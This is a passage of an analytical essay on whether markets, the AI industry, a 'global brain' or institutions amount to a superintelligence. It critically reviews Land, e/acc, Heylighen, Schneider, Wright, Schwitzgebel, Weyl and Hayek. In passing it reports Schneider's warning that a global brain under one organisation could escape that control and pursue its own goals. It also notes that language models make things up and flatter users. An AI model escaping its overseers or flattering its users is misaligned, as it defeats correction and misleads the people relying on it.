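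The 2022 paper presents the ratio as holding in each of fifty years, but those are not fifty separate tests. Accumulated production in 2019 includes all production up to 2018 and differs from the 2018 total by only about 2 per cent. The data show only that two smooth curves rose by about the same factor over half a century.

Garrett accepts the risk, since the model's validity as an economic tool rests only on the fixed ratio, according to *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016). Even a perfectly fixed ratio wouldn't be evidence about minds, because a world that spent its energy on hospitals would fit the equation as well as one that spent it on computing. Garrett does give the continuation view a reason to think that inertia keeps a civilisation from easily shedding what it has already built.

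### Technosphere, capital and entropy

In *Humans and Technology in the Anthropocene* (2014), Peter Haff, a geologist at Duke University, uses the name "technosphere" for the world's networks of power, transport, communication, finance and government, together with the people who work in them. No one designed it as a whole, and he argues that most people cannot influence its large-scale behaviour. They can't switch it off either, because without fertiliser, lorries and refrigeration most of today's population would starve.

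Haff proposes two rules that together explain why the arrangement lasts. Most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere going, and the technosphere must give most people the conditions they need to survive and work. These rules are a more careful form of Butler's bargain between machines and their servants. As with Butler's bargain, the second rule holds only as long as the technosphere depends on human workers, so it would not protect people in an economy that could run without them.

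The British philosopher Nick Land goes much further, and claims that capitalism is itself an artificial intelligence. In *Machinic Desire* (1993) he presented its history as an invasion from the future by a machine intelligence that has to build itself out of human resources. *Teleoplexy* (2014) is more sober and draws on the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea of roundabout production. A fishing village can catch more if some of its people stop fishing to make nets, and more still if others build boats and then a shipyard. As an economy grows, more of its effort goes into making tools that make other tools. Land argues that making better machines eventually becomes the end, and human wants become a means of paying for them. He regards a loop that keeps improving itself in this way as intelligent, which is why he thinks capitalism is already an AI.

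The invasion from the future makes good sense if it only means that beliefs about the future affect what people build now. Investors pay for factories today because they expect profits later. They are often wrong, and around 2000 they paid for far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and many lost their money. The reversal of means and ends is also less complete than Land suggests, because shipyards still close when people stop buying fish.

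Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022, draws a moral from a similar picture. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos". *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) says that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture free energy and turn it into waste heat, and that life does this well, civilisation better, and the combination of technology and capital better still. It concludes that people should speed the process up and shouldn't insist that the intelligence it produces be biological.

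The movement takes its physics from Jeremy England's *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), which showed that anything that copies itself must release at least a certain amount of heat. This minimum doesn't drive anything to copy itself, just as the least fuel a car needs to reach Paris doesn't make anyone go there. The second law of thermodynamics also rules some processes out without determining which of the others happen. A forest fire and a data centre of equal power produce heat at the same rate, so a physical tendency towards waste heat wouldn't favour the data centre. Even if physics did favour machines, it wouldn't follow that people ought to help.

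### Who pays for the computers

The AI industry is the best place to look for a machine that the economy is building. People and firms pay an AI company to use its models. The company rents computing from data centre owners, who buy chips and electricity. With more computing, the company can train larger models and serve more customers, and better models attract more money from customers and investors.

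According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026), the chipmaker had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93 per cent of it from data centres. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

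Anthropic's sales covered about 97 per cent of its operating costs for the quarter, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was far larger, but most of that was an accounting charge. Its future commitments equal about thirteen years of sales at the third-quarter rate, and it will struggle to meet them unless its sales keep growing or investors keep supplying money.

Nvidia's data-centre sales were more than six times Anthropic's revenue for a similar period. Other AI companies have paying customers too, but Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta buy many of the chips, partly with borrowed money and partly with profits from advertising, shopping and software. Someone who buys running shoes after seeing an advertisement on Instagram helps to pay for Meta's chips without having asked for AI. Some of the money also comes from Nvidia itself. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up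 to $10 billion in Anthropic, which was buying computing that runs on Nvidia's chips.

Company accounts don't separate these sources, so an exact split is impossible. Judging by Anthropic's figures, customers now seem to pay most of the cost of running an AI company. New construction depends much more on money from investors, lenders and the profits of older businesses, all of it risked on customers who have yet to appear.

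The wider economy gives less support to the bet so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with the effect of the stock-market boom. The first figure understates how much companies are spending, partly because most of the money goes on imports. But Furman found the evidence that AI has made the economy more productive "debatable and not large". If so, AI isn't yet raising incomes enough to pay for its own expansion.

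Data centres also account for only a small part of the energy use that some describe as a planetary metabolism. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that they consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and that their consumption had been growing by about 12 per cent a year. At that rate they would use about 520 terawatt-hours in 2026, roughly 0.3 per cent of all the energy that Garrett and his colleagues count for 2019, or perhaps two or three times as much if one includes the fuel that power stations burn to generate it. AI accounts for only part of this. Most of the world's energy still goes into moving vehicles, heating buildings and running factories.

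### Purpose, selection and by-product

"The economy is building an artificial mind" can mean three things. Building one may be a purpose, which requires a person or organisation that has this goal and adjusts its actions to reach it. It may be a selection effect, in which competition favours whoever moves towards the result, so that the result becomes more common whether or not anyone wants it. Or the mind may be a by-product of things that people do for other reasons.

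Much of AI's early history fits the by-product story. Nvidia made its name selling graphics chips to people who played video games. Drawing a game requires many simple calculations at once, and so does training a neural network. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the current boom. People who posted recipes and film reviews on the web likewise produced text from which language models would learn. Neither they nor the gamers meant to contribute to AI, and this is about as close as history comes to Pawlowski's novel.

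But by-products do not tend toward any particular outcome. Consumers also paid for fax machines and photographic film, which led to no such machine. In hindsight, any successful technology has a trail of purchases behind it, just as any lottery winner has a trail of lucky events.

Selection can push technology in a direction, but only towards whatever wins. A firm that answers customers' questions more cheaply with AI will take business from its rivals, and the survivors will use more AI. But the customers are choosing cheap, useful answers, which a small program that does one job well may provide better than a general intelligence would. Selection made Butler's watches smaller, for example, but gave them no tendency to become anything more than watches.

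The idea of a machine nobody planned is only half true, because some companies are deliberately trying to build one. OpenAI stated in its 2018 charter that it wants to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and that it will attempt to build such systems itself. But nobody planned the combined result of all these efforts, including how fast they go, how much power they use and how they affect everyone else. The aim belongs to particular companies, each trying to build its own machine before the others do. The economy as a whole has no such aim, just as it had no aim of building jet aircraft when Boeing did.

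For the same reason, growth in computing doesn't imply a single mind. Nvidia sells chips to competing companies, and each pays for passwords, encryption and lawyers to keep its systems separate. Even inside one data centre, a model may hold thousands of conversations at once, and what it learns in one doesn't normally reach the others. Twice as many chips could mean twice as many conversations, one model twice as large, or another company entering the market. Total power use is also weak evidence of a single mind. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the superorganism that Hagens describes uses nearly a trillion times as much and, he thinks, has no mind.

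### Refusing the machines

If AI is obligate in Schmachtenberger's sense, we would expect people who refuse it to lose out and eventually give in. Two kinds of refusal became visible in late 2026.

On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction. The main index of chip-company shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026).

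Nvidia reported its $115.8 billion quarter in the middle of all this, but that figure covered past sales. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money for the next round of building, which depends most on investors. The infrastructure they have already paid for might still survive a crash. Many people who bought British railway shares in the 1840s lost heavily, yet the trains kept running. AI chips are a worse legacy than railway lines, though, because they go out of date within a few years.

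Voters objected more directly. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November, and opponents of the industry won nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons. These results count against the idea that people can't see what the system is doing or won't give anything up to stop it.

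The votes are less certain to reduce the total amount of computing. The United States has tens of thousands of towns and counties, and a developer that one of them turns away can try another. The residents can also keep using AI that runs elsewhere. Italy did something similar with nuclear power. It shut down its reactors after a 1987 referendum and remained a rich country, contrary to what Schmachtenberger's plough story would suggest, but it also imported electricity from France, much of it nuclear.

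Governments have had more success when they acted together. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out chlorofluorocarbons, which were cheap, profitable and useful in refrigerators but destroyed the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join brought much less of the advantage that makes a technology obligate. Agreement was easier because substitutes were available and only a few companies made the chemicals. Advanced AI chips also come from very few companies, but nobody yet has a substitute for what they do.

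## From a communication network to a single mind

Anyone who expects the human social system to become a mind has to explain how it would start to think, since a planet full of computers isn't yet a mind. The most developed explanation is the global brain hypothesis, in which the network of people and machines would come to sense, learn and decide as a brain does. The idea was mostly a comparison for its first century, and nobody proposed much of a mechanism until the 1970s.

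### Telegraph cables and jellyfish

Moynihan traces the idea back to the American geologist James Dwight Dana, who studied Pacific crustaceans on an expedition that left in 1838. Dana noticed that several lineages had evolved larger heads and smaller abdomens. He concluded that all animal life tends towards bigger brains, and in 1864 he announced that the Earth had entered an "Era of Mind". Darwin dismissed the theory as madness. Others looked for signs that the planet itself was growing a brain, and the telegraph was an obvious candidate. In 1877 the German philosopher Ernst Kapp compared the cross-section of a telegraph cable with that of a nerve fibre.

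In April 1930 a London theatre put on *Brain*, a play by Lionel Britton in which humanity builds an artificial brain in the Sahara. The brain outgrows the desert and does all the world's thinking, while people lose their independence and work in unison like nerve cells. Britton, a socialist, thought this would be good. The philosopher Bertrand Russell admired him but pointed out that a brain rules its body as an autocrat, and asked whether there was any reason to suppose "that hair and nails like being cut".

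After the atom bomb, Oliver Reiser, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, argued that humanity needed a world brain to survive. He thought radio and radar were already its nerves, but that civilisation was still like a jellyfish, which has nerves but no brain, and "must get a head". But jellyfish have lived without a brain for more than 500 million years, so an animal can have a nervous system indefinitely without its nerves gathering into a centre.

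The word "noosphere", from the Greek for mind, came out of conversations in the 1920s between the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky and the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Vernadsky meant a new layer of the Earth that thinking beings reshape, as living things had earlier reshaped its rocks and air. His evidence included the growing quantity of artificial chemicals. Teilhard expected human thought to converge into one super-consciousness, a "single thinking envelope" around the planet (quoted in Heylighen, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*). Vernadsky's noosphere plainly exists, as farmland seen from the air shows. Only Teilhard's requires a single mind, and his reasons for expecting one were largely religious.

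The physicist Peter Russell, who coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982, and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress later suggested that a new level of organisation emerges at around 10 billion parts. They thought a brain had that many neurons and the Earth would soon have roughly that many people. Heylighen replies that the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons. Even a perfect match would prove little, because what matters is how the neurons work together. An elephant, for example, has about three times as many neurons as a person.

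### A new level of control

Turchin proposed a mechanism in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) that he called a metasystem transition, in which systems that used to run separately come under a new level of control and become parts of a larger system. Suppose each traffic light in a town runs on its own timer, and the town then installs a computer that adjusts all the timers to suit the traffic. The timers still change the lights, but they are now parts of a larger system controlled by the computer. Turchin saw the same pattern in the evolution of many-celled animals from single cells, and he expected people to go through it next.

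He also used the idea to explain how nervous systems became more intelligent. In the simplest ones, each sensor connects to one muscle, so the same touch always produces the same twitch. At the next level, nerve pathways connect with one another in a fixed pattern, and the response can depend on several signals at once. Learning comes next, when experience changes the connections, and then thinking.

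Heylighen argued that the internet was about to take the last two of these steps. By 2007 it already had a vast memory, senses such as cameras and keyboards, and something like muscles in the machines that people operated remotely through it. But people still had to make almost every link between web pages by hand. He and his student Johan Bollen designed a way for the web to create links automatically.

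They borrowed Hebb's rule from neuroscience, which says that when one neuron fires shortly after another, the connection between them grows stronger. On the web, pages take the place of neurons. When the same person reads one page soon after another, the link between them grows stronger, and unused links fade. If many people reach a page by a roundabout route, the web adds a direct link.

Suppose a website about bicycles has a page on flat tyres. Its author has linked this page to one on tools and, as an aside, to one on the history of rubber. The tools page links to a page on tyre levers, the small bars that prise a tyre off its wheel, but the flat-tyre page doesn't. Each link starts with a strength of 10 and loses a tenth of its strength every week. A reader who follows a link adds 1 to its strength. A reader who gets from one page to another through a third adds 0.5 to the strength of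 a direct link between them, which the site creates if it doesn't exist.

In the first week, 20 readers go from flat tyres to tools, and 16 of them carry on to tyre levers. The link to tools grows to 9 + 20 = 29, and a new link to tyre levers appears with a strength of 16 × 0.5 = 8. In each later week, 12 of the 20 readers take the new link. The other 8 still go to tools, and 4 of them carry on to tyre levers, so the new link gains 12 + (4 × 0.5) = 14.

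| Link from "Flat tyres" to | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 10 | 29 | 34.1 | 38.7 | 42.8 |
| History of rubber | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Tyre levers | none | 8 | 21.2 | 33.1 | 43.8 |

By the fourth week, the strongest link leads directly to the page where most readers ended up, although no author made that link.

A program can then use the links to answer questions by what Heylighen calls spreading activation. It gives one unit of activation to the page that best matches the question, and the activation spreads along the links in proportion to their strength. Here the flat-tyre page passes 0.47 of its unit to tyre levers, 0.46 to tools and 0.07 to the history of rubber. If the tools page passes its whole share to tyre levers, the tyre-levers page ends up with 0.93 and becomes the answer, even if the word "levers" wasn't in the question.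 In Heylighen and Bollen's prototype, the words "building", "work" and "paper" together activated "office".

This is a real form of learning, and it needs no central planner. But the rule strengthens links to whatever people click on, whether or not it is useful or true. If the readers had watched a video of a cycling accident instead, the link to that video would have strengthened just as fast.

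In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen treats the learning web as a case of stigmergy, the biologists' term for how insects coordinate through traces they leave in their surroundings. When an animal crosses a field, it flattens the grass, which makes the same route easier for the next animal, and eventually there is a path nobody planned. Links between web pages work in much the same way. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, used the links people had already made, counting a page as important if other important pages linked to it.

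Stigmergy can also produce something new, as when wasps add cells to a nest that other wasps have begun. Heylighen's human example is Wikipedia, where a typical article had a few dozen editors who had never met and simply reacted to the text they found. He sees the web as humanity's global workspace, a term from a theory that explains consciousness as a shared space where the brain's specialised parts can use one another's results.

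According to the theory, however, the brain's workspace holds very little at a time, and whatever enters it becomes available to the rest of the brain. The web holds billions of pages at once, and none of them reaches everybody. Wikipedia also depends on editors who understand what they are reading, so most of the intelligence in this example is in the people. An ant can follow a trail without knowing anything about food, but someone who corrects an article on malaria has to know something about it.

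Heylighen regards deciding as the hardest function to automate. He expected ranking methods, online auctions and shopping programs to take over more and more of it, with goals set by the demands of the public as a whole. He insists that no person, organisation or machine would be in control. This is hard to reconcile with Turchin's transition, which consists of a new level of control. Heylighen answers that control can be spread through a system, as it is in a market. But the ranking methods he admired do have controllers. Google, for example, decides how its search engine ranks pages and changes the method when it chooses.

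### Heylighen's deadline

In 2007 Heylighen tentatively predicted that most of the developments he forecast would happen within 10 to 20 years, so by 2027. He said that one failed prediction shouldn't count against the whole model, but that several would be enough reason to abandon it. That period is nearly over, so it is fair to check his predictions.

He imagined an automated distribution network resembling the body's circulation. Robots would load containers, which would travel through tunnels to the basement of each house and carry rubbish away. He mentioned prototypes in the Netherlands, but no city has built such a network. Automation has gone furthest inside warehouses, and Amazon announced in 2025 that it had a million robots. Driverless taxis and delivery drones operate in some places, but in most cities a person still carries parcels from the van to the door.

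Heylighen's prediction of a computer immune system has held up better. He expected software to tell friend from intruder as white blood cells do, and many security programs now learn how a network normally behaves and respond to anything unusual. When one customer encounters a new virus, the supplier can protect its other customers within minutes, but not those of rival companies. These programs can also cause harm that resembles an autoimmune disease. In July 2024, a faulty update from one supplier, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals.

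The evidence so far goes against Heylighen's forecast of a global consensus on values. He thought that people everywhere already agreed on the basics and that fast communication would lead them to settle on the same standards. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved further apart, especially on tolerance and personal freedom, with rich Western countries moving away from the rest. Nearly everyone still condemns murder and theft, but they already did in 2007, so this agreement isn't evidence that values have converged since then. The network itself has also divided, with China blocking both Google and Wikipedia, his two favourite examples of the emerging global brain.

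The learning web now exists, but private companies own it. YouTube, TikTok and Amazon all record which videos or products the same people watch or buy, and use these patterns to recommend more. Each company keeps what its system has learned private, whereas Heylighen had imagined a public web whose links would improve for everyone.

One forecast was largely right, two were half right and one was wrong, which is a respectable record for a futurist but weaker evidence for a superorganism. Heylighen admits that a more modest theory of globalisation could explain most of the trends he describes, but defends his model because it gives specific predictions such as these. The successes came from companies selling separate products to separate customers. The two forecasts that most needed the world to act as a whole, a common circulation and common values, have been the least accurate.

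### People and programs as nodes

Heylighen's web would have become intelligent mainly by learning from its users. The newer versions of the hypothesis give AI a much larger part.

Goertzel, who founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen, was early to predict that the network would become a mind. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) quotes an essay in which he called the internet "merely the larval form" of a new kind of intelligent organism, a "global Web mind". He expected superintelligence to belong to the network rather than to any one program in it, so each program could be fairly limited. One might transcribe speech, another translate it and a third check the facts, and they would call each other as needed. In 2017 he launched SingularityNET, an online marketplace where AI programs can buy one another's services.

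So far, however, the most capable systems have come from companies that train one large model, which can transcribe, translate and check facts by itself. Goertzel may yet be right about the next stage, since developers increasingly make many copies of a model work as a team. But one company usually owns the whole team, which makes it quite unlike an open market of independent programs.

Schneider offers the most careful current version, an argument with four premises. The first is that AI will become "hyperintelligent", a word she uses both for superintelligent systems and for what she calls savants, which far surpass people in some respects and fall short in others. She considers this premise true because language models already count as savants. They can write ten pages in seconds, but they also make things up and flatter their users.

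Next she claims that at least one such AI is, or will be, a global brain system. Such a system must have an integrated presence across the internet, include or cooperate with the leading apps and search engines, and adapt as a whole in ways that are hard to predict from its parts. Schneider doesn't know whether any existing system qualifies, partly because governments may run secret ones. Writing in January 2025, she expected the premise to become true within five to ten years, barring unforeseen events.

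Schneider's third premise is that people become "d-nodes", or dynamical nodes, which both send information to the system and receive it. A humidity sensor only sends information, but a person scrolling through a social media feed does both, because each pause or click changes what the feed shows next, and what it shows affects what the person does. Brain implants would strengthen the connection, but Schneider thinks a phone is enough. Her last premise is that if the others are true, people connected in this way are part of a global brain, and she concludes that they will be.

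The conclusion follows, but the argument depends mainly on the last premise. A patient and a doctor exchange information in both directions, and each changes what the other does next, yet nobody thinks the patient is part of the doctor's brain. Schneider herself doubts that using a laptop makes it part of a person's mind, because the connection is too loose. It would be odd if a connection too loose to make the laptop part of the person were close enough to make the person part of a brain. A node in her sense may be little more than a regular user whom the system influences, though that influence would still be worrying.

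She also allows for more than one global brain and points out that even experts may be unable to tell where one ends and another begins. The same app can serve several networks that each use its data differently. A person with two phones and accounts at five technology companies might be a node in several global brains at once, whereas a neuron belongs to only one brain.

She worries that separate AI services could combine into uncontrollable megasystems. She points to companies such as Alphabet, which already connects its search engine, email, maps and AI models and lets them share data. Services from competing companies also interact, and nobody designs or tests the combination. She says testing each product separately is like studying a single bird to explain how a flock behaves. She cites as evidence an OpenAI experiment in which AI teams playing hide-and-seek hoarded objects to keep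 them from their opponents. The experiment shows that programs can find strategies nobody expected, but it isn't evidence that separate services will merge, since the programs were only learning to win the game they were trained on.

A more ordinary example supports Schneider better. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers priced the same textbook on fly biology automatically. One seller's program set its price just below the other's, while the other's set its price about 27 per cent above the first. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they pushed the price above 23 million dollars before anyone stepped in. Neither seller would have found the fault by testing its own program, and nothing in the arrangement was a mind. Schneider's control problem is therefore real whether or not a global brain ever exists.

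In *The God Test*, published in June 2026, the journalist Robert Wright updates Teilhard's noosphere. He imagines a global brain whose neurons "increasingly consist not just of human brains but of AIs", as quoted in Undark's *The Case for the AI-Powered Global Brain*. Wright calls a language model a brain of brains because it has absorbed a condensed version of what humanity has written. A network of people and such models would be a "brain of brains of brains".

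In the podcast interview *"The God Test" AI as Cosmic Reckoning* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), Wright explains why he expects so much of these new neurons. Neural networks trained on images developed edge detectors much like those in the human visual system, although nobody had programmed them to. He infers that, with the right data, training could reproduce any mental equipment that evolution has given people. If he is right, an AI could do whatever a person does in the communication network, but that would not settle whether the network as a whole would think.

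Reviewers disagreed about the book. Kirkus Reviews found it a compelling case for changing ourselves to bring AI closer to human values, while Publishers Weekly's *The God Test* called it "intriguing but unconvincing". Bayesian Investor's *The God Test* (2026) judged that Wright fell somewhat short of his aim to warn of AI's dangers more effectively than the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* objects on political grounds, arguing that AI now calls for scepticism and democratic control and that Wright is too ready to accommodate it.

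Undark's reviewer, the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy, finds it jarring when Wright moves from the mathematics of language models to their capacity for deception and empathy. He also sees a dissonance in warning that AI could cause a catastrophe and then recommending it as a teacher of empathy. He finds Wright's suggestion that evolution may have a purpose the most contentious, since it would make a noosphere full of AI a purposeful superorganism. Such a purpose would be a reason to expect a global mind even without a mechanism for producing one. Otherwise, Wright needs a mechanism as much as anyone else does.

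Replacing the network's human members with AI might also make the network less intelligent. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on 787 people who had guessed the weight of an ox at a fair. The middle guess was within one per cent of the truth, because people had made different mistakes and these largely cancelled out. If they had all used the same chatbot's guess, they would all have made the same mistake, and nothing would have cancelled out. For the same reason, Heylighen argued that a global brain should encourage as much variety among its members as possible. A few companies now supply most of the AI that people use, so each member may be better informed while the network has fewer independent opinions to draw on.

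### One mind or many

The network already stores information, learns from its users and solves problems that no individual could. These abilities don't make it a single mind, since a good library and its librarians do much the same without being one. Shared aims, unified control or consciousness might make the network a single mind.

Public demand, which Heylighen proposes as the source of shared aims, seems unlikely to produce them. The internet carries a fraudster's emails as well as it carries updates for the filter that blocks them, and nothing in the network as a whole selects between the two. People have conflicting wishes too, but a person who wants both to sleep and to finish a report eventually has to do one of them.

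Whether a communication network is a single mind depends mostly on how it is controlled. A mind doesn't need a single control center. An octopus has about two-thirds of its neurons in its arms, which can feel and grasp with little help from the brain. But the arms share a body, so they must all move in the same direction to escape a predator. The internet has no such constraint, so parts of it can pursue incompatible goals for decades.

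A company or a government could impose unified control on a large part of the network. Schneider calls a global brain under one organisation "leashed in", and she warns that it might escape that control and pursue its own goals. Whether or not it escaped, such a system would be closer to one mind than anything Heylighen describes, but much less a continuation of humanity as a whole, because it would pursue its owner's aims or its own. Features such as openness, variety and the absence of a ruler make the global brain appealing, but they also keep it from being a single agent.

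Consciousness might unite a system in a different way, but even Spencer thought the comparison between a society and an organism failed here. Heylighen quotes him as saying that consciousness is concentrated in one part of an animal but "diffused throughout the aggregate" in a society. Each citizen feels, but the society has no separate feelings of its own. Schneider does not claim that a global brain would be conscious.

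The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has questioned whether materialists, who think that consciousness depends only on how matter is organised, can agree with Spencer so easily. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), he asks readers to imagine two kinds of alien. One resembles a squid and thinks with its many limbs, which can detach and still communicate through flashes of light. The other looks like a woolly mammoth but has millions of ants in its head instead of neurons. Both talk, plan and seem to have feelings. Most materialists would accept that such creatures are conscious. If they are, the parts of a conscious being can be scattered, and they can be animals themselves.

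Schwitzgebel then points out that the United States also has scattered, living parts that exchange enormous amounts of information. It defends its borders, takes in resources, responds to threats, keeps track of itself through a census and issues statements about its own condition. Of the features that materialists usually consider important for consciousness, he can find none that a rabbit has and the United States lacks. He allows that readers might reject materialism rather than accept that the country is conscious, or might conclude that any theory of consciousness will have some bizarre consequence.

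The philosopher François Kammerer published a reply in the same year. He argued that materialists could deny that the United States is conscious if they held that a group isn't conscious when its behaviour depends on conscious members who have an elaborate idea of the group. A country's apparent thoughts depend on its citizens' thoughts about it, as when a soldier goes to war because he believes that his country is at war. The mammoth's thoughts don't depend on such ideas, because the ants in its head have no concept of the mammoth. Schwitzgebel answered that Kammerer had given too little theoretical reason to accept this principle. It also seems strange that, under the principle, a country could become conscious if its citizens stopped thinking about it.

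The readers who strengthened the link to tyre levers wanted to mend their bicycles and weren't thinking about the web, so they were more like the ants than the soldier. Kammerer's principle wouldn't apply to AI programs that aren't conscious. A global brain made up of unwitting users and unconscious programs might therefore be a better candidate for consciousness than the United States if it were organised in the right way, but nobody has shown that it would be.

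Even if Schwitzgebel's argument succeeded, it wouldn't establish the single mind that the hypothesis needs. Whatever makes the United States conscious would presumably make France, Japan and perhaps Google conscious too. The world would then have many large minds, some sharing people, and showing that they form a single mind would take a separate argument.

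## Whether institutions are already superintelligent

If a superintelligence doesn't have to be a single mind, one may already exist. The boldest version of the continuation view holds that markets, firms, states and cultures are already superintelligent, even without a global brain, because they can do what no person can, and that AI extends them.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, made this case in two talks in late 2025. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* covers the first, in which he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. His examples were corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which have "capabilities that humans do not have on their own". In the second, on 1 December, he said that "we are the superintelligence", according to the Columbia Data Science Institute.

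### Weyl's case

Weyl thinks large groups can act together because of common knowledge, which is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody knows what the others see. When a child laughs, they all learn that the others see it too, and only then can they act on it. Weyl also praises Kaizen, the system of continual small improvements that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers had to guess which facts about the whole process would help most. Workers who had those facts found ways to improve their own step.

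His definition would include two people at one piano, who can play music that neither could play alone, but nobody calls them superhuman. DeWitt, in *The other superintelligence*, tries to show that human groups are superintelligent in a stricter sense, arguing that they have every important property of the AI that people fear. A country has complex goals, acts on the world and often does harm, and no individual can stop it. He adds that a country must be more intelligent than any individual because it consists of many individuals. That doesn't follow, since a crowd trying to leave a burning theatre by one door may do worse than one person would. He is more convincing when he argues that groups control their members. Laws and customs do govern individuals, and even affect their feelings, such as the guilt that many Americans feel when they aren't being productive.

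Weyl himself says this superintelligence works badly. He says censorship keeps Chinese communities from forming common knowledge, and social media in the West favours divisive voices. He recommends tools such as Polis, used in Taiwan, which shows people where opposing camps agree. At Columbia he urged his listeners to learn "how to be the superintelligence you want to see in the world", which sounds more like a plan for improving institutions than a description of existing ones.

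On AI, Weyl mainly argues that separating digital systems from people makes them dangerous, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. He thinks it also makes them less useful, because they play no part in how people produce things. The danger is real, but machines can also provide stabilising feedback. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell several per cent within minutes while automated programs traded with each other. The slide in a leading futures contract ended after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds.

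Weyl's warning also partly supports the successor view, because there would be no point in telling engineers not to separate AI from people if they couldn't do it. He argues for building one kind of superintelligence but doesn't rule out the other kind.

### How a market handles a shortage

The price system is the best example of an institution that uses more knowledge than any of its members has. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the main economic problem is that nobody has all the relevant facts. Many of these facts are local and short-lived. A shipper, for example, may know that a steamer is about to leave half empty. Statistics can't convey such facts to a central planner, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality.

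Hayek used the example of a tin shortage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mine floods and a market's supply falls from 100 tonnes a month to 80. Buyers compete for the remaining tin, and the price rises from $30 a kilogram to $36. The higher price can lead people who know nothing about the mine to make up the shortfall.

| | What they know | Tonnes a month before | Tonnes a month after |
|---|---|---|---|
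| Solder maker | The tin in a phone costs only a few cents | uses 50 | uses 48 |
| Can maker | Some foods keep as well in aluminium or glass | uses 35 | uses 28 |
| Pewter maker | Customers won't pay much more for a tankard | uses 15 | uses 10 |
| Scrap dealer | Old circuit boards are worth melting down at $36 | supplies 0 | supplies 6 |

The three users save 14 tonnes and the dealer adds 6, which covers the missing 20. They would have done the same if the mine had been fine and a battery company had started buying 20 tonnes a month. The can maker's orders also push up the price of aluminium, so a flood on another continent leads a window manufacturer to use a little less of it. A planner who wanted this result would have to question all these people, and some of them couldn't answer until a higher price made them look for alternatives.

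Hayek wrote that "the whole acts as one market", although none of its members surveys the whole field. He thought it just conceivable that a single mind with all the information could reach the same solution, but he was impressed by how little each person in a market needs to know. A market is therefore more a way of managing without a superhuman mind than an example of one.

He admitted that the adjustments are never perfect and that the system works less well when prices are rigid. The history of tin supports this. For decades an international council of governments bought tin to keep its price from falling too far. The high price encouraged users to switch to aluminium and outside producers to mine more. In October 1985 the council ran out of money, and the price fell by about half.

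Prices also reflect people's wishes only as far as they can pay. If pewter collectors outbid a cannery that supplies refugee camps, the tin goes into tankards, and nothing in the price mechanism corrects this. The larger problem for Weyl is that superintelligence usually means doing better than people at nearly everything, and markets have a much narrower ability. They are extremely good at allocating scarce goods, but they can diagnose a rash or prove a theorem only by paying a person or machine that can.

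### Testing groups for intelligence

Psychologists have looked for this kind of general ability in small groups. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether groups have a similar factor.

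They first randomly assigned 120 people to 40 groups of three. For up to five hours, each group brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed together. One factor, called *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation between groups, and the next largest accounted for 18 per cent. Each group then played draughts against a computer. A group's *c* score correlated at 0.52 with how well it played, so *c* accounted for about 27 per cent of the differences in play. Neither the average intelligence of a group's members nor that of its cleverest member significantly predicted how well it played.

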